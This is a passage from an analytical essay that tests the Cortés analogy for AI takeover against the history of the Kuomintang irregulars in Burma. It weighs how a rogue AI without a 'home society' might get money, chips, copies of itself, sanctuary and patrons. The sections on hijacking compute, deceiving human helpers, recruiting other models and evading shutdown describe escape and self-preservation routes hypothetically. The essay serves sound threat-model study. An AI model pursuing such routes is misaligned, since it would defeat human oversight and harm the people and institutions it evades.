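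In the essay, Kokotajlo argued against a simple model in which an AI starts in a laboratory with almost no resources, and so needs godlike powers to beat the rest of the world combined. He imagined people with AI advisers defeating people without them, until the advisers were in charge. In a talk four months later, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror can win one battle, gain allies and use them in the next, so he doesn't have to fight everyone at once.

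Other writers have taken the analogy further. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, an online essay, suggests that an AI might attack before it is strong enough to be sure of winning, because it fears rival AIs will act first. Humans might then defeat it, as the Aztecs could have defeated Cortés. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* adds the examples of the Norman knights, the Manchu conquest of China and the East India Company, and argues that a superintelligent AI would have a much larger advantage than Cortés did.

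### The missing home society

One objection to the analogy has four steps:

1. Conquerors such as Cortés drew on a home society for people, arms, credit and reinforcements.
2. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, would have no home society.
3. A force without a home society cannot get enough of these things elsewhere to conquer its hosts.
4. The conquests are therefore a poor guide to AI takeover.

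The closest published version may be an argument by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a company to automate work. In an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, they questioned why anyone would imagine a separate AI economy. Besiroglu said it was much more efficient for AI to use existing supply chains and markets than to "set up shop on some island somewhere". They did not say that an AI without a home society could never conquer anyone, but their argument about efficiency implies that an AI would depend on the human economy for a long time.

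Patel replied that conquerors had also depended on their hosts. The Spanish relied on local labour to mine silver, and the East India Company had few British people in India relative to the number of Indians, yet both took over. This is a good answer to the claim that economic dependence prevents conquest, but it doesn't answer the objection about a home society, because the Spanish and the Company both had one.

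Kokotajlo writes that the Spanish and Portuguese conquests were "more or less completed without support from home", although he accepts that both countries sent some reinforcements. He also thinks Cortés and Pizarro may have got their first audiences only because they claimed to represent a large state.

His own figures suggest that home support mattered more than this. Cortés landed with 500 Spanish troops, or 600 according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a textbook chapter. He suffered heavy losses when he fled the Aztec capital in 1520, but he had about 1,000 Spanish troops for the final assault, so at least 400 of them must have arrived after him. Many probably came with a Spanish force, twice the size of his own, that had landed to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and took the survivors into his army. His reinforcements came from Spain's colonies even though he was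 a rebel.

Spain could also survive failed expeditions. After his talk, someone asked Kokotajlo about conquistadors who had failed, and he guessed that six to twelve other parties had wandered around the Americas and died of starvation or something similar. A society that keeps sending expeditions needs only a few to succeed, and it can hold what they take. World History Encyclopedia calls the conquistadors the "vanguard of empires" and notes that local government and permanent settlers had replaced them by the middle of the century.

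But Spain needed to supply only a small contingent, whose weapons and experience Cortés could not have found in Mexico. Kokotajlo puts Cortés's local allies at 80,000 to 200,000 in the final assault, so the Spaniards were only about one percent of the force. The irregulars also found most of their men locally and depended on governments for what they could not get in the hills.

### Opium, rifles and chips

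The table compares the irregulars with a rogue AI on the five things a home society supplies. Neither Kokotajlo nor Patel makes this comparison.

| What a metropole supplies | Where the irregulars got it | What a rogue AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Opium and tolls, plus subsidies in the early years | Earnings, theft or free compute |
| Arms | Taiwan and the United States, later the black market | Chips, and a model good enough to compete |
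| People | Mostly recruits and conscripts from the hills | Copies of itself, and some human helpers |
| Protection | Remote hills, Taiwan's diplomats, then Thailand | Machines or countries where nobody shuts it down |
| Orders | Taipei, with less and less authority | A way to keep its own aims stable |

Money was the easiest thing to replace. The irregulars had opium, which people already wanted, and they could charge other traders for passage without growing or owning any of it. In business trials, AI agents have found nothing comparable and have earned no money.

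Even an AI with money would need someone willing to sell it what it lacked. In the discussion below Kokotajlo's talk, one commenter points out that plunder can pay for reinforcements and supplies. But when Taipei tried to buy ammunition for the irregulars from Thailand in 1950, Thailand refused. By the late 1960s the irregulars could buy American rifles with opium money, but only because the United States had filled the region with weapons for other wars.

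Chips are harder to get than rifles because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and governments can easily identify those companies' largest customers. But a rogue AI could rent or hijack chips already in use instead of buying new ones, much as the irregulars bought rifles meant for Lao soldiers.

Renting compute is riskier than buying a rifle, however, because a cloud provider can close an account at any time, while an arms dealer can't disable a rifle after selling it. If an AI hijacked computers instead, their owners could wipe them. For its equipment to be as secure as the Third Army's, an AI would need chips in a building it controlled, with electricity and people to make repairs. It would have to persuade, pay or deceive those people, and any of them could betray it.

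Providers might not want to close the account, though. In *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a cloud company notices that a very capable rogue AI is renting its machines. If the company reported this, the authorities would probably confiscate the AI without compensation, so someone at the company copies the AI's weights and sells access to them instead. Other providers oppose identity checks because rogue AIs are good customers. The scenario is fictional, but Thai police behaved similarly when they guarded the opium they were supposed to seize.

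### Old soldiers and old models

An AI can add to its numbers more easily than an army can. The irregulars had to recruit or conscript men, feed them and train them, and many of those men had no wish to invade China. An AI with enough compute can start another copy that already has the same skills. The copy also doesn't age or form family ties, whereas the irregulars grew old, married local women and wanted their children to become Thai citizens. By 1987 Ly Wen-huan was nearly blind, and the irregulars' Chinese schools were struggling to pass on even their language.

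But an AI model becomes outdated much faster than a soldier ages. The irregulars remained useful to Thailand for more than a decade after settling there, partly because mountain warfare changed slowly. AI agents went from failing simple replication tasks in 2023 to copying themselves in tests in 2026. An AI that had escaped in 2023 and never improved would now be badly outclassed by legal competitors and by the systems looking for it.

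An AI without a home society would have trouble keeping up with stronger models. In *Rogue Replication Timeline*, rogue AIs can improve themselves only through small-scale further training and better software around the model. When a stronger model leaks, it quickly replaces most of them.

An older AI could install the stronger model on its own machines, but the new model's aims would come from its own training, so the old AI would be giving its resources to a system that might not share its aims. It could try to retrain the new model to share them, but even AI companies, with far more resources, cannot reliably give their models the aims they want.

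Cortés solved a similar problem by recruiting the men who had come to arrest him. Some rogue AIs in the scenario try to recruit in a similar way, by freeing other models from AI companies. Whether this could work depends on whether the other models would join. Patel expects copies to coordinate more easily with one another than with people. That is more convincing for copies of the same model than for models from competing companies.

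### A sanctuary for software

The irregulars operated openly. Burma knew where their headquarters were, and foreign newspapers wrote about them, but the irregulars were fairly safe until Burma and China settled their border.

Software could hide much better than an army, especially on household devices. But searches can also be much faster, since Chinese troops had to cut their way through the jungle, while a cloud provider could check all its machines remotely. An AI that wanted to grow would also be easier to find, because it would have to use a lot of compute and deal with many people.

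An AI without a home society might do better to find a country that would leave it alone. In *Rogue Replication Timeline*, many governments make it a crime to pay or help rogue AIs, while a few welcome the extra labour. Thailand made a similar choice to those few in the 1960s, when it called the Kuomintang irregulars refugees and let them guard its border.

However, few places could sustain an AI as the Shan hills sustained an army. The irregulars could live almost anywhere that had rice, water and a mule track. A large AI needs data centres, reliable electricity and replacement chips from abroad, so a country that sheltered it would have a lot to lose from an embargo. In the interview, Patel raised the possibility of an embargo on a country that used AI to grow explosively and alarmed the United States. Besiroglu thought an embargo could plausibly stop the growth, but added that other countries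 would have a reason to copy the policy. An embargo would work less well if several large countries ignored it.

The irregulars' sanctuary lasted about ten years because Burma and China took that long to trust each other, but the irregulars' presence also gave the two governments a reason to cooperate. *Rogue Replication Timeline* ends with similar cooperation, reached much faster. A very capable AI escapes in October 2027, and within months the United States and China cooperate to install secure hardware to cut off rogue AIs' compute. The escaped AI's more capable successor then negotiates a settlement that gives it territory in space. The irregulars' history makes the cooperation between the United States and China somewhat more believable, but also suggests that it could take years if each government suspects the other of using the rogue AIs.

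### Who would support a rogue AI?

Some governments might well use such AIs. Washington armed the irregulars to pressure China without admitting it. Thailand used them because they were cheaper than two more divisions of its own. In *Rogue Replication Timeline*, governments provide the starting resources for AIs that carry out cyberattacks, partly because the attacks are hard to trace. These AIs also earn some of their own money, which makes them cheaper for the military. Scott suspects that a similar saving attracted the CIA to the irregulars.

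But a government needs a rogue AI less than Washington needed Li Mi. In 1950 the Americans had no other army available on the Yunnan border. A government that wants to attack a rival's computers today can use a model it controls, and several companies and countries can supply one. It would have a reason to deal with a rogue only if the rogue was much better or could take the blame. It might also start with an AI that followed orders and later lose control of it, as Taipei lost control of the Third Army.

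Criminals have fewer alternatives, because AI companies try to stop them from using the best models. A criminal group could provide bank accounts, false identities and people to look after the machines, and the AI could help with fraud or theft in return. The irregulars and the Thai police had a similar arrangement, in which each side had something the other needed. Such a partnership would also expose the AI to its partners' enemies. Phao, the Thai police chief, was a valuable protector until he fell from power, and a criminal gang is much easier to arrest than a chief of police.

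A patron can also withdraw its support. Taipei's influence in 1953 came largely from things that the troops could not easily buy with opium money. An AI that depended on one patron for chips might be fairly obedient, but if it found another supplier, the patron could lose control without noticing.

### From reconquest to trade

The irregulars entered Burma hoping to return to Yunnan. By the late 1960s the CIA considered opium their overriding interest. The need to earn a living was one cause of the change, and there were probably others, including age and repeated defeats.

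A self-funding AI could face similar pressure. In the earlier example, each copy earns $200 a day, and companies or police shut down five percent of copies daily. If the copies spend all their profit on new ones, their number grows by about 12 percent a day. If they spend half of it on some other cause, it grows by a little over 3 percent. Starting from the same size, the first group would be about a hundred times larger than the second after two months. *Rogue Replication Timeline* also predicts that AIs that concentrate on money will spread more efficiently.

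An AI without a home society could reinvest everything at first and pursue its cause later. Tuan Shi-wen made roughly that argument when he said he needed opium money to keep fighting Communism, though this was probably not his only reason, since he seems to have enjoyed the money. An AI might be better at waiting, because exact copies would all start with the same aims and have no use for personal luxuries.

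Erdil doubts that digital minds would keep their values fixed just because they can be copied perfectly. He told Patel that their values could drift, for instance because the old ones worked badly in a new environment. Besiroglu added that digital information often disappears quickly, as broken web links show. An AI could preserve its weights more carefully than most people maintain their websites, but its behaviour would also depend on its later training and the records it kept, and both could change.

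Independence does not always make aims smaller. Cortés also disobeyed his superiors, but he did it to conquer an empire. The empire had many discontented subjects, and he feared that another Spaniard would conquer it first. The irregulars, by contrast, had the Chinese army to their north and a profitable opium trade to their south. A rogue AI would probably also adjust its aims to what it could achieve, so it would become more dangerous as its opportunities grew.

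### What one failed army can show

The irregulars are a poor example of an army without outside support, because they grew only when they had patrons. They tripled in number while the United States and Taiwan were arming them, and Taiwan helped them recover in the later 1950s. After 1961 opium sustained them, but they did not grow again. Khun Sa's army did grow on drug money without a state sponsor, but he too needed neighbouring governments to tolerate him.

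They also never conquered anything they could keep. The loss of their home society does not explain this, because they invaded Yunnan when they had more foreign support than they would ever have again. Li Mi was counting on the process Kokotajlo describes, in which early victories bring allies who make the next victory easier. His men took Kengma without a fight, but the people of Yunnan did not rise. Cortés's allies had resented Aztec rule and seen that he could win battles, but the Yunnanese had little reason to think that a few thousand irregulars could defeat the Chinese army. The case is therefore better evidence about what a force needs to survive than about what it needs to conquer.

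The history of one army cannot settle the question. People remember the irregulars because they lasted, while most of the hundred or so armed bands in the Shan State never became important. Kokotajlo's examples have the same weakness, since he chose three men who won. He says that he is not a historian and that his cases prove nothing about AI.

A more serious difficulty is that an AI might not stay weak. The irregulars needed governments because they could not make rifles or shoot down many aircraft. Erdil expects AI systems eventually to do most of the work in the economy. He accepts that they could then probably take over if they all decided to, but doubts that they would, because they would already receive most of the income and breaking the rules would have drawbacks. Patel answered that the East India Company conquered India's rulers even though it could have kept trading with them.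 By that stage, the AIs would hardly need a home society, because the human economy would already depend on them.

An AI could also gain power by invitation. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* describes how a Ming general opened a pass in the Great Wall to the Manchus in 1644 so they could help him defeat a rebel army. The Manchus won and stayed to rule China. Thailand also asked armed foreigners for help against rebels, but it had many more soldiers than Tuan and Ly and could tell them to disarm once the rebellion was over. The lack of a home society would seriously handicap an AI on the run, but it would matter much less to one that governments and companies were already using.
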